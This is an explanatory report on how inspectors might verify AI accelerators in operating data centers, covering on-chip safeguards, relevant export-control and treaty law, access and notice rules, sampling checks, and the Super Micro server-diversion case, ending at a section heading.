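# Physically inspecting AI chips inside operating data centers

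## What a chip inspection is and who has proposed one

A chip inspection is a visit to a working data center by outsiders who check whether the AI chips installed there are present, genuine and unaltered. The outsiders may come from a regulator, a foreign government, an international agency or an accredited auditing firm, and whoever sends them is called the inspecting body. As of December 2026, no inspecting body checks running AI chips for tampering. Export officials visit some foreign sites to see whether chips are still where the buyer promised to keep them, and a few research groups have sketched how a fuller inspection might work.

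Chip inspection appeals to people who want to govern AI because hardware is easier to track than software. Someone with access to a trained model can copy it in hours, but few companies can make the chips that trained it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips as well as buildings because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A secret data center may also be hard to find, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch.

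### From chip to cluster

The chips to be inspected are accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each is packaged with its own fast memory. Several accelerators sit on boards inside a tray, a removable drawer that is usually the smallest unit a technician takes out. The trays slide into a rack, a cabinet somewhat taller than a person. In recent designs, the whole rack works as one machine, called a rack-scale system. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, for example, hold 18 trays with four GPUs in each. A fast internal network connects the GPUs, and liquid piped through the trays removes their heat. A cluster is a large number of racks networked so that a single job can run across all of them.

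The largest clusters in late 2026 hold hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A cluster of 200,000, housed entirely in 72-GPU racks, would have about 2,800 racks and 50,000 trays. A small team could walk past every rack in a day or so, but opening every tray would take much longer, and most of the difficulty of inspection comes from that difference.

A data center's operator may not own all the chips inside it. Another company may own them, and a tenant may be renting them or keeping its own equipment in the operator's hall. An operator who agrees to an inspection is therefore not necessarily agreeing on behalf of the owner or the tenant.

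### On-chip safeguards, and why detection may have to do

An on-chip safeguard is a function in the chip, or in its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device), that reports or limits how the chip is used. Reporting a chip's location is probably the simplest case. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, servers in known places around the world exchange messages with the chip and time its replies. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away (half the round trip). Adding delay can make the chip look farther away than it is, but the upper limit still holds because nothing can make the signal travel faster.

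That limit applies to whatever device sent the reply. The server recognizes the chip because the chip signs its messages with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart regard this key as the main security problem. Anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location by having an ordinary computer in an approved city answer with the stolen key while the chip runs on another continent. Extracting the key for this purpose would be tampering, which is a physical or firmware change meant to defeat an on-chip safeguard or falsify a chip's identity.

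Tampering is hard to prevent outright because the chip's owner has it in a private building for years, can bring in any tool, and can practice on spares. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered the case where the owner is a state determined to hide a violation. They concluded that both safeguards built into chips and monitoring devices attached to chips "will likely be circumventable" until research and development on them has gone much further.

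Detecting tampering is easier than preventing it. A seal or enclosure only has to ensure that breaking in leaves a mark the intruder cannot repair. The designer can then accept that a capable state will defeat the protection on one chip, provided it cannot do so on thousands without leaving traces. But someone has to inspect the chips for those traces, and the owner has to expect the inspection. Even designs meant to respond to tampering by themselves may need inspection. Scher and Thiergart discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), devices in which a secure processor sits beside the accelerator, possibly inside an enclosure that destroys the chip when it senses an intrusion. A foreign government relying on such a device would still want to know that the enclosure in the rack is the one the maker installed.

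### Three depths of examination

"Inspection" can mean anything from reading a serial number to dissolving a chip in acid, so it helps to separate three depths.

| Depth | What happens to the machine | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-rack check | The rack stays shut and keeps running | Establishing that the declared chips are there, by counting, reading labels and having chips identify themselves over the network |
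| Open-tray examination | A technician shuts down a tray and pulls it out | Finding swapped, added or altered parts on the boards |
| Laboratory examination | A chip leaves the site for imaging or dismantling, which often destroys it | Finding changes inside the chip, by comparison with a reference chip or design file known to be genuine |

The deeper inspections further down the table cost much more, but they could reveal more kinds of tampering. An inspector can't see a part soldered onto a board while the rack is shut, or detect a change in the silicon by looking into an open tray. Most published proposals concern the first depth in the table, and some of the disagreement about whether inspection is feasible seems to come from people picturing different depths.

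### Who has proposed inspections, and for what

Scher and Thiergart make the most direct case for physical visits in a report on how countries such as the United States and China might check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Most of the technical tools they review need years of development, but they argue that access can often substitute for technology. If a state admits foreign inspectors, the inspectors can do by hand some of what a secure chip would one day do remotely. Scher and Thiergart write that inspections to establish where AI chips are "could be implemented immediately". Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Someone must also guard the supply chain, because counting declared chips does not detect smuggled ones.

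They also suggest using access to check limits on the connections between groups of chips. Training a model across many machines requires the machines to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires little. So a state could agree to run its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could serve a finished model but could not efficiently join up for a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access and hardware monitoring to verify this, but they would not need to see anyone's code, which would appeal to a host worried about secrets.

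The substitution argument seems sound for counting chips and checking wiring, because an inspector standing in the hall can see both. It is weaker for tampering. Counting a chip tells an inspector nothing about its firmware or silicon, and checking those would require the much more intrusive steps of stopping machines, opening them, and taking some away. "Implemented immediately" applies only to the closed-rack check, not to the other two depths of inspection.

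Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for verifying computing that uses thousands of chips for months. One layer consists of security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Visits to examine chips are not a separate layer, but the technical layers still depend on trusted hardware, since both sides have to vet the taps and the sensor data is analyzed on chips under physical guard. Baker and colleagues also list an unsolved research task, which is to determine whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code in which engineers described its design. This laboratory examination is relevant both to chips that left the factory with a hidden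 flaw and to chips that somebody altered later, and buyers who distrust the supplier would care about both.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. It lists data center inspections among the methods that need the suspected country's consent, unlike methods such as satellite imagery. A country whose consent is required can also bargain over what the inspectors see.

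A proposal from 2025 combines remote and physical checks. Chips would report on themselves continuously, and inspectors would examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. These inspections would serve only to keep the remote reports reliable. Because an operator could not predict which racks inspectors would pick, tampering with any of them would risk detection, so a fairly small number of examinations might protect a very large cluster. The number needed depends on how many chips an operator would have to alter to cheat.

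### The law in December 2026

No law in force provides for inspections of this kind. The closest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill introduced in May 2025 and approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July to add it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress reliably passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them and that the text of the defense package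 was still to come. The Act is close to passage, but its wording may still change.

The wording in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the defense bill in June, gives a good idea of what to expect. Within a year of enactment the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go to or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The definition gives four routes:

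- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, by a US-headquartered company or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timed signals to a trusted server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Physical audits are one of several options. Commerce would decide which to require, and its choice could vary by region and company. The definition does not specify who performs an audit, how much warning the operator gets, or what the auditor may touch.

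Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), objects to the word "periodic" because an operator who knows the inspection date can move incriminating items off site beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits alongside scheduled ones for this reason. Rehman disclaims any legal experience, but the point seems right. However, "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require short-notice visits in its regulations.

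It is less clear whether Commerce would choose audits at all. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need ten full-time staff for the extra work, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't list site visits, so exporters, their customers or hired firms would presumably carry out any audits. Commerce also has less reason to pay for visits if software can count chips remotely, and remote checks look more practical than they did. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, as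 Newsroom America relayed in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since announced that firms renting out its chips outside the United States must adopt Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, mainly targets Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule also adds license requirements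 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. This is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. The rule's summary provides for licenses, customer due diligence and reporting, but no program of site visits. Visits would be poorly suited to enforcing the rule, because an inspector in a data center cannot see who is renting the machines.

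Existing and pending checks cover where chips are and who uses them, but not whether anyone has altered them. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report evidence of tampering with a security mechanism; the March committee version, as Rehman quotes it, required the rule to include that duty. Starting two years after enactment, Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale. Neither provision requires anyone to open a rack and inspect the chips, and the bill exempts chips inside the United States. If an operator in an approved country kept every chip in the approved building but rewrote the firmware so that the chips misreported the work they do, they would still pass both an inventory audit and a location check.

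## Getting inspectors into the building: notice, access rights and escorts

The Chip Security Act would leave the Commerce Department to decide how much warning an operator gets before an audit and what the auditor may touch. Inspectors in other fields already work under rules on both points. Those rules are only analogies, since they weren't written for AI chips, but they show what governments and companies have been willing to accept.

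### The right to enter

A government inspecting data centers in its own country would get its right of entry from a statute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Companies would start by reporting how they use their data centers. Regulators might later visit to verify that nobody has tampered with the chips or with on-chip safeguards such as location tracking. Belfield wants the inspections to match the usage reports, so an anomaly in a report would be a natural reason to choose a site.

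In the United States, inspectors may need a warrant to enter a data center even if a statute authorizes the inspection. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting the business of a violation by showing that they chose it under a general plan based on neutral criteria. Choosing data centers at random would probably qualify.

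A government cannot enter a building in another country unless that country agrees, either in a treaty or case by case. The inspecting government's leverage comes mostly from its ability to refuse sales. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists three candidates for checking exported chips: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporting company (voluntarily or as a condition of export), and independent auditors accredited by the Bureau. The accreditation system does not exist yet.

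### Four models of access

The table compares the terms of four existing regimes.

| Model | Warning before access | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| US export end-use check | No fixed period; depends on the host government | Trade restrictions, after 60 days of obstruction |
| Nuclear complementary access | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | Referral to the nuclear agency's board, then possibly the UN Security Council |
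| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site | Action by the other member states, then possibly the United Nations |
| EU inspection of critical cloud providers | "Reasonable notice", or none if notice would defeat the purpose | Daily penalties; banks may have to drop the provider |

**US end-use checks.** The Bureau of Industry and Security checks some foreign buyers before it licenses an export and visits others after delivery. Officers posted to US embassies do much of this work, with the host government's permission. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends officials along. Under a policy the Bureau set in October 2022, a buyer whose government blocks a check for 60 days can be added to the Unverified List, which makes US goods harder to buy. After 60 more days, the buyer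 can be added to the Entity List, which can cut off almost all its access to US goods.

Sixty days' notice is tolerable for checking whether chips are still in the building, because a buyer that has resold them in another country will struggle to get them back in that time. It is much easier for a buyer to hide alterations to chips it still holds, because it only needs clean replacements.

**Nuclear complementary access.** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a right of complementary access in states that accept its Additional Protocol, a 1997 addition to ordinary nuclear inspection agreements. The agency must give 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and planned activities. Inspectors already at a site for another purpose can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The state may send escorts as long as they do not delay the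 inspectors.

The two-hour rule seems well suited to a data center campus with several halls, because an inspector who arrived for a routine count in one hall could then ask to see a rack in another. But the Protocol also bars the agency from checking a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so a chip regime built on a fixed yearly sample of racks would need broader permission than the Protocol gives.

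**Challenge inspections for chemical weapons.** Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the point of entry, and the treaty organization's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. Once the team arrives, the inspected state has up to 36 hours to bring it to the edge of the site and up to 108 hours to let it inside. The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

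So a host could have five days or more between the warning and the inspectors' first look inside. The treaty partly makes up for this by requiring the host, within 12 hours of the team's arrival, to start recording vehicles that leave the site. That would help against someone trucking chips away, but would do little against someone swapping in trays from a storeroom on the site.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, nearly three decades after the Convention took effect. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) attribute this kind of disuse to states' unwillingness to accuse a violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an AI inspection automatically. Random selection would also avoid the need for an accusation, without requiring agreement on what counts as unusual.

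**EU inspections of cloud providers.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest of the four to a chip inspection, because it already gives public officials a right to enter commercial data centers and look at the hardware. It is meant to stop a failure at one technology supplier from spreading through the financial system. Three European financial authorities choose which suppliers count as critical, and one of them becomes each supplier's "lead overseer".

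Under the European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022), the lead overseer may enter any business premises of a critical supplier and seal premises or records for as long as the inspection requires. Officials must carry a written authorization stating the inspection's subject and purpose. The inspection covers the systems, networks and devices that serve financial firms. Read narrowly, this would cover a rack of GPUs that banks use to run AI models, but not a rack used only to train models for other customers.

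These rules allow surprise inspections, but advance notice is the default. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025) describes an annual plan, shared with the supplier, that includes the main inspections for the year. A formal decision then sets the start date and names the inspectors. Overseers can skip the notice in an emergency or where warning would make the inspection ineffective, and a search for tampering would fit the second exception well. After the visit, the supplier can check the facts in the inspection report, and recommendations follow within three months.

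After at least 30 days of non-compliance, a supplier that resists faces penalties of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. A cloud company is probably more afraid that regulators will make banks end their contracts with it. That threat would matter less to AI developers with few bank customers.

The European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, on November 18, 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The program has been fully operational since January 2026, according to Eurofi (2026), a European financial policy forum, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) planned the first complete oversight cycle for 2026. Officials at the authorities' December 2 conference in Paris expected specialist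 AI developers to qualify eventually, but announced no designations and gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The article mentions no completed inspection, so the program does not yet offer public lessons about what happens once officials reach a server hall.

The right of entry is also weaker outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some of the providers' EU subsidiaries. According to the authorities' guide, overseers can inspect a data center outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authority does not object. Otherwise, they must work from whatever documents they have. A US data center could therefore stay closed to them even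 if it serves European banks.

### When three companies share a hall

When the operator, the chips' owner and the tenant are different companies, each can block part of an inspection. The operator controls the doors and usually the technicians. The owner can decide whether anyone may take the chips apart. A tenant may have a contract for uninterrupted computing, and its data may be on the machines being inspected.

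DORA shows that a right to enter a data center may not cover all the machines inside. PwC Legal's list of the 19 critical suppliers includes Equinix, which rents data center space to other companies. Suppose an AI company with no financial customers puts its own racks in an Equinix hall. Article 39 would let overseers enter the hall but not open those racks, which fall outside the inspection because they serve no bank.

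A chip inspection regime could make the duty to allow inspections follow the chip, whoever runs the building. The first buyer would accept inspection as a condition of purchase or export, and would have to write the same condition into every lease, resale and hosting contract. Under those contracts, the operator would agree to let inspectors in, and the tenant would agree in advance to interruptions. Inspecting chips already in service would require a law or renegotiated contracts, since their buyers made no such promise.

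DORA uses contracts in a similar way. Article 30 requires banks' contracts for critical services to include rights of access, inspection and audit. It also lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance when an inspection would affect the rights of other customers. That exception makes sense for a bank checking its supplier's backup procedures, but it would be risky in a search for altered chips, because almost every large data center has other customers whose rights an operator could cite.

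In its compliance guidance, Amazon declined to give customers data center tours and offered independent auditors' reports instead. It argued that each tour would expose many other customers to an outsider. That concern is reasonable, but an auditor's report on whether doors lock and visitors sign in provides little information about the chips.

### From the gate to the rack

Large operators regularly admit outsiders, including auditors, repair contractors and equipment makers' engineers. According to Amazon Web Services' public description of its data center controls, an approved employee must apply on a visitor's behalf and give a business reason. The visitor shows identification on arrival, signs in and stays with an authorized escort. Microsoft's documentation describes similar rules for its Azure data centers, where a visitor's badge opens no doors. Visitors there pass through metal detectors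 when they enter and leave the server floor, and may bring only approved devices. Cameras cover the front and back of every rack.

An inspector could follow all of these rules without losing much. But the operator's staff control every stage of the visit. An employee sponsors it, a manager approves it, and an escort can end it. Inspectors arriving on two hours' notice can't wait for staff to decide whether their business reason is good enough.

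The nuclear and chemical regimes vet inspectors long before any visit. The IAEA sends each state the names of proposed inspectors, and the state has three months to object. It must then issue visas that allow repeated entry for at least a year. A chip inspectorate could keep a similar list. Hosts would complete their background checks when an inspector joined the list, leaving only an identity check at the gate. A host might stall by rejecting everyone, so the rules would need a limit on objections or a reserve of inspectors from countries the host has already accepted.

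Recruiting inspectors may be easier than some pay comparisons suggest. Inspectors looking for altered boards do not need to know how to train a frontier model. Their work is closer to that of server technicians or hardware security specialists, who earn less than senior machine learning engineers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry that those engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. Former employees of a rival chip or cloud company would be well qualified, but the host would have good reason to object to them.

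Inspectors can also do general safety training in advance. A modern 72-GPU rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and has coolant running through it, and server halls can be loud enough to require ear protection. Inspectors need to know the evacuation signals, what they must not touch and what to do about a leak. Each site has its own layout and fire system, so they will still need a briefing on the day, but it should take minutes if they have already done the general training.

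Escorts are a tighter constraint. A guard or an office employee can escort an ordinary visitor, but an inspector who wants to open a tray needs a technician qualified to shut it down. A team of six working in pairs would occupy three such technicians per shift, and these technicians also repair failures. If an operator said at 3 a.m. that it had nobody to spare, the inspectors would have trouble telling whether that was true. A regime could require each large site to keep a minimum number of qualified escorts on call, much as sites already keep staff on call for outages.

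A camera, microscope or laptop could carry secrets out or malicious software in, so an operator will not want inspectors to connect their own equipment. Inspectors will worry that the operator could rig any equipment it supplies. Chemical weapons inspectors bring approved equipment, which the host may examine at the point of entry. A stronger arrangement would be for inspectors to bring two identical instruments and let the host choose one for them to use and one to keep and dismantle. Inspectors who hid something in either instrument would risk being caught, because they couldn't know in advance which one the host would take apart.

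### How much warning

The value of short notice depends on how fast an operator can undo its alterations. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator has 20 technicians on duty around the clock, and each takes two hours to replace an altered tray with a clean one. Together they replace ten trays an hour, or 40 chips at four chips per tray.

At 40 chips an hour, an operator could remove the evidence from 80 chips with two hours' notice and from 960 with 24 hours' notice. The 120 hours that a host can take to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention would be enough for 4,800 chips. Sixty days of obstruction would be enough for 57,600, more than a quarter of a 200,000-chip cluster. A day's notice would therefore give an operator time to hide a small experiment, but not tampering across a whole cluster. The operator would also need spare trays, and it would be hard to keep so many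 sudden replacements out of the maintenance records.

Inspectors can make that wave easier to see by collecting the chips' identities over the network just before they announce a visit, and again on arrival. Any chip that has disappeared in between needs an explanation. This check fails if the operator has extracted the old chips' private keys and moved them to the replacements, but it still makes a quick swap harder.

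Even two hours' notice is too long to catch altered firmware, because an operator can reload software on thousands of machines at once, perhaps within minutes. Shorter notice therefore helps mainly with physical tampering. To detect altered firmware, inspectors would need records that were made before the notice and that the operator can't rewrite.

With very short notice, inspectors may arrive when a training run is using every rack, when the qualified escorts are off duty, or when technicians are busy with a leak. If inspections regularly cause expensive interruptions, operators will stop cooperating and lobby for exemptions.

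Much of this conflict disappears if inspectors seal the hardware at short notice and have it opened later. They could arrive with two hours' notice, pick racks at random and seal the selected trays without shutting them down. Technicians could then open the trays a day later, once escorts are available and the training run has reached a checkpoint, which is a saved copy from which it can restart. The operator loses its chance to swap the hardware but keeps some control over when the machine stops. The power to seal premises under DORA is a rough precedent. Sealing a whole hall would be a mistake, though, because technicians need to reach failed machines. If a sealed tray fails before it is due to be opened, an inspector should watch its removal.

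### Can managed access reach a random tray?

Managed access rules let a host shield sensitive items from inspectors while showing compliance by other means. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers from desks. In exceptional cases, the host may let only one inspector into part of a site. The Convention also lists "random selective access", in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter, and allows the same approach for a building's contents.

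Most of this fits a data center well. The operator could cover neighboring racks, turn off screens and hide customers' names. It could also number every tray, so that inspectors can draw from a list without learning which tenant uses which machine. Inspectors could still examine the trays they draw, and protecting the data on them is a separate technical problem.

Letting the host refuse even a few of the trays that inspectors select, and offer others instead, would make the inspection almost worthless. Suppose one percent of trays contain altered chips and the inspectors draw 100 at random. They have about a 63 percent chance of drawing at least one altered tray. If the host may reject five of the 100 as too sensitive, it will reject the altered ones, and the inspectors will find something only if they draw six or more. The chance of that is about one in 1,900.

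Under the chemical treaty, a host can give less than full access if it makes every reasonable effort to address the concern in another way. The nuclear Additional Protocol also allows managed access, but the arrangements may not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance that nothing undeclared is going on. The nuclear wording is better for random checks of chips, because an operator could decide how inspectors see a tray and, within limits, when, but could not stop them from seeing it. If an operator still refused, the inspecting body could record the tray as failed.

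Excluding whole areas from inspection has the same effect as rejecting trays. If a government declares a hall military and bars inspectors from it, anyone who wants to use altered chips can put them there. A treaty might still exclude such halls, because states may refuse to sign otherwise. The inspecting body should then leave those chips out of its count of verified chips and not assume that they resemble the rest.

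### Fewer visitors at sensitive sites

Some people would respond to these problems by sending fewer foreigners to the most sensitive data centers and relying more on automated checks. A visitor to a leading developer's main cluster might learn about its layout, networking or security weaknesses, any of which would be valuable to a hostile government. A remote check that returns only a chip's identity and location reveals much less.

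Several proposals make visits a backup to monitoring, although for different reasons. Avellar would use signal timing as a first check and send people when something looks wrong, because visits take a lot of labor. Video tours directed by an auditor would be cheaper than visits but easier to fake, including with AI-generated footage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also favor continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. In their data on 33 arms-control treaties, inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to another.

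*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft agreement, led by the United States and China, that would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. The number of inspections could fall as developers produced tamper-resistant safeguards. Inspectors stationed on site would make the notice period largely irrelevant, though few hosts would accept them today.

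That order seems right, because remote checks are only as reliable as the devices that make them. Starting with automation at the sensitive sites would rely on untested safeguards where a cheater has the most to gain. A host also may not find automation less intrusive than inspectors, who leave after each visit, since it requires keeping a foreign-approved device connected to the host's best machines all year.

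Changing who visits may do more to prevent spying than cutting the number of visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that in 95 percent of bilateral arrangements, states inspected each other directly, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors about 47 percent of the time. An inspector from a neutral organization would still need vetting, but would have less reason to spy than an employee of a rival government. The host could also keep most of the team out of the server hall. One inspector would go in with an escort, identify the selected tray and follow it to a room near the entrance, where the others could examine it without seeing the rest of the cluster.

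## What inspectors can check without opening a rack

Inspectors in the server hall cause the least disruption if they leave the racks shut. The table lists five checks they can do this way, starting with the weakest. The times are rough estimates for three pairs of inspectors in a 200,000-chip cluster.

| Check | What it establishes | Time | Does work pause? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
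| Counting racks and trays | The right number of boxes is there | One shift | No | Whether the boxes contain working chips |
| Reading labels | The boxes carry the expected serial numbers | Nine shifts for every tray, or half a day for 300 | No | Whether a label belongs to the machine it is on |
| Comparing labels with a registry | The maker issued those numbers and nobody has declared them elsewhere | Minutes, once inspectors have the numbers | No | Copied labels, or sales that nobody reported |
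| Watching a chosen machine run a test | The machine computes as fast as the declared model | Perhaps half an hour per machine | Yes, on that machine | Which chip did the work, or whether anyone has altered it |
| Having each chip sign a fresh challenge | A particular key responded just now and vouched for approved firmware | Seconds per chip, with many chips at once | Not if the operator has set the chips up for it | Where the chip is, whether someone copied the key, and changes to the silicon or board |

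### Counts, labels and registries

The accelerators in a 72-GPU rack sit inside the trays, under metal plates that carry coolant. An inspector looking at a closed rack therefore counts trays and assumes that each holds four working accelerators.

Serial numbers are weak evidence. Anyone who has handled a machine or its paperwork can read its number, and nothing ties a sticker to the chip underneath. Reading the number electronically helps a little, because an empty box won't respond, but the operator controls the software that reports the number and could falsify it. Even a label that was accurate when applied may be out of date, since technicians swap boards during repairs.

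Labels are more useful with a registry, because inspectors can then spot a number that appears in two places or belongs to a scrapped machine. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which countries would declare their data centers, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the expected chips. Scher and Thiergart think a registry could be ready in under a year, although millions of AI chips already exist and, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally.

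Inspectors should pick random entries from the registry and look for those machines on the floor, to find any that are missing. They should also pick machines on the floor and check that they appear in the registry, to find any that are undeclared. The sample can be fairly small. If one percent of the registered machines are missing, a random sample of 300 registry entries has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

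But a registry is accurate only if it is kept up to date. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the server maker Gigabyte had sent the machine to Malaysia. A manufacturer may know where it delivered a server but not where the buyer sent it next, so every later owner would have to report sales and moves.

### The Super Micro case

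The best evidence on superficial inspection comes from a US criminal case about servers made by Super Micro Computer. A March 2026 Department of Justice press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, sets out the charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on the company's board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

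Prosecutors allege the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. It bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025.

According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the purchases were large enough to worry Super Micro's own compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and began audits. Chang allegedly worked with the buyer's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

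In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas in a rented warehouse and that the real servers had already gone to China.

The Commerce Department planned its own check that December. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for it by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and that surveillance cameras recorded the work. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and reports a further allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say that the replicas fooled the Commerce inspectors, so the August audit is better evidence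 of a check that failed.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes gives November 12 as the date of the plea agreement. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and sentencing is set for September 2027.

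The plea is strong evidence that the smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove every detail in the indictment or anyone else's guilt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. Gerut (2026) reports that a board-led investigation found no evidence that the company's current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

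### What a running data center would have changed

The auditors in August were in a warehouse, where nobody expects servers to be switched on. Companies often have legitimate reasons to store servers, such as an unfinished building, so finding them switched off didn't prove anything.

Moving the same audit to a data center would not have made the count or the labels much more reliable, because replicas can be installed in racks with the same stickers they would carry in boxes. Electricity use is much harder to fake. If each of the 2,107 servers held eight GPUs and drew about 10 kilowatts under load, which is typical for such machines, together they would need about 21 megawatts, plus cooling. Someone could use that much power to run heaters, but would need a grid connection the size of a small town's and would have to pay for the electricity. An auditor who asked for the buyer's meter readings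 as well as its leases would have had a much better test of whether the data center existed.

At a running site, inspectors can also ask to see servers work. If nearly all the servers in August were replicas, switching on one or two at random would probably have exposed the fraud. Detecting partial fraud requires testing only a few more. EconoTimes also describes a Taiwanese indictment alleging that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If replicas had replaced those 74, inspectors who tested five of the 130 at random would have had about a 1 percent chance of picking only genuine ones. Testing a few machines properly is more useful than counting all of them. Inspectors could also run these tests in a warehouse if they had a powered bench.

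None of these checks help if the auditor is in on the fraud, because they can accept a false meter reading as easily as a false count. Inspections need at least some evidence that other people can check later without trusting whoever collected it.

### Watching a machine work

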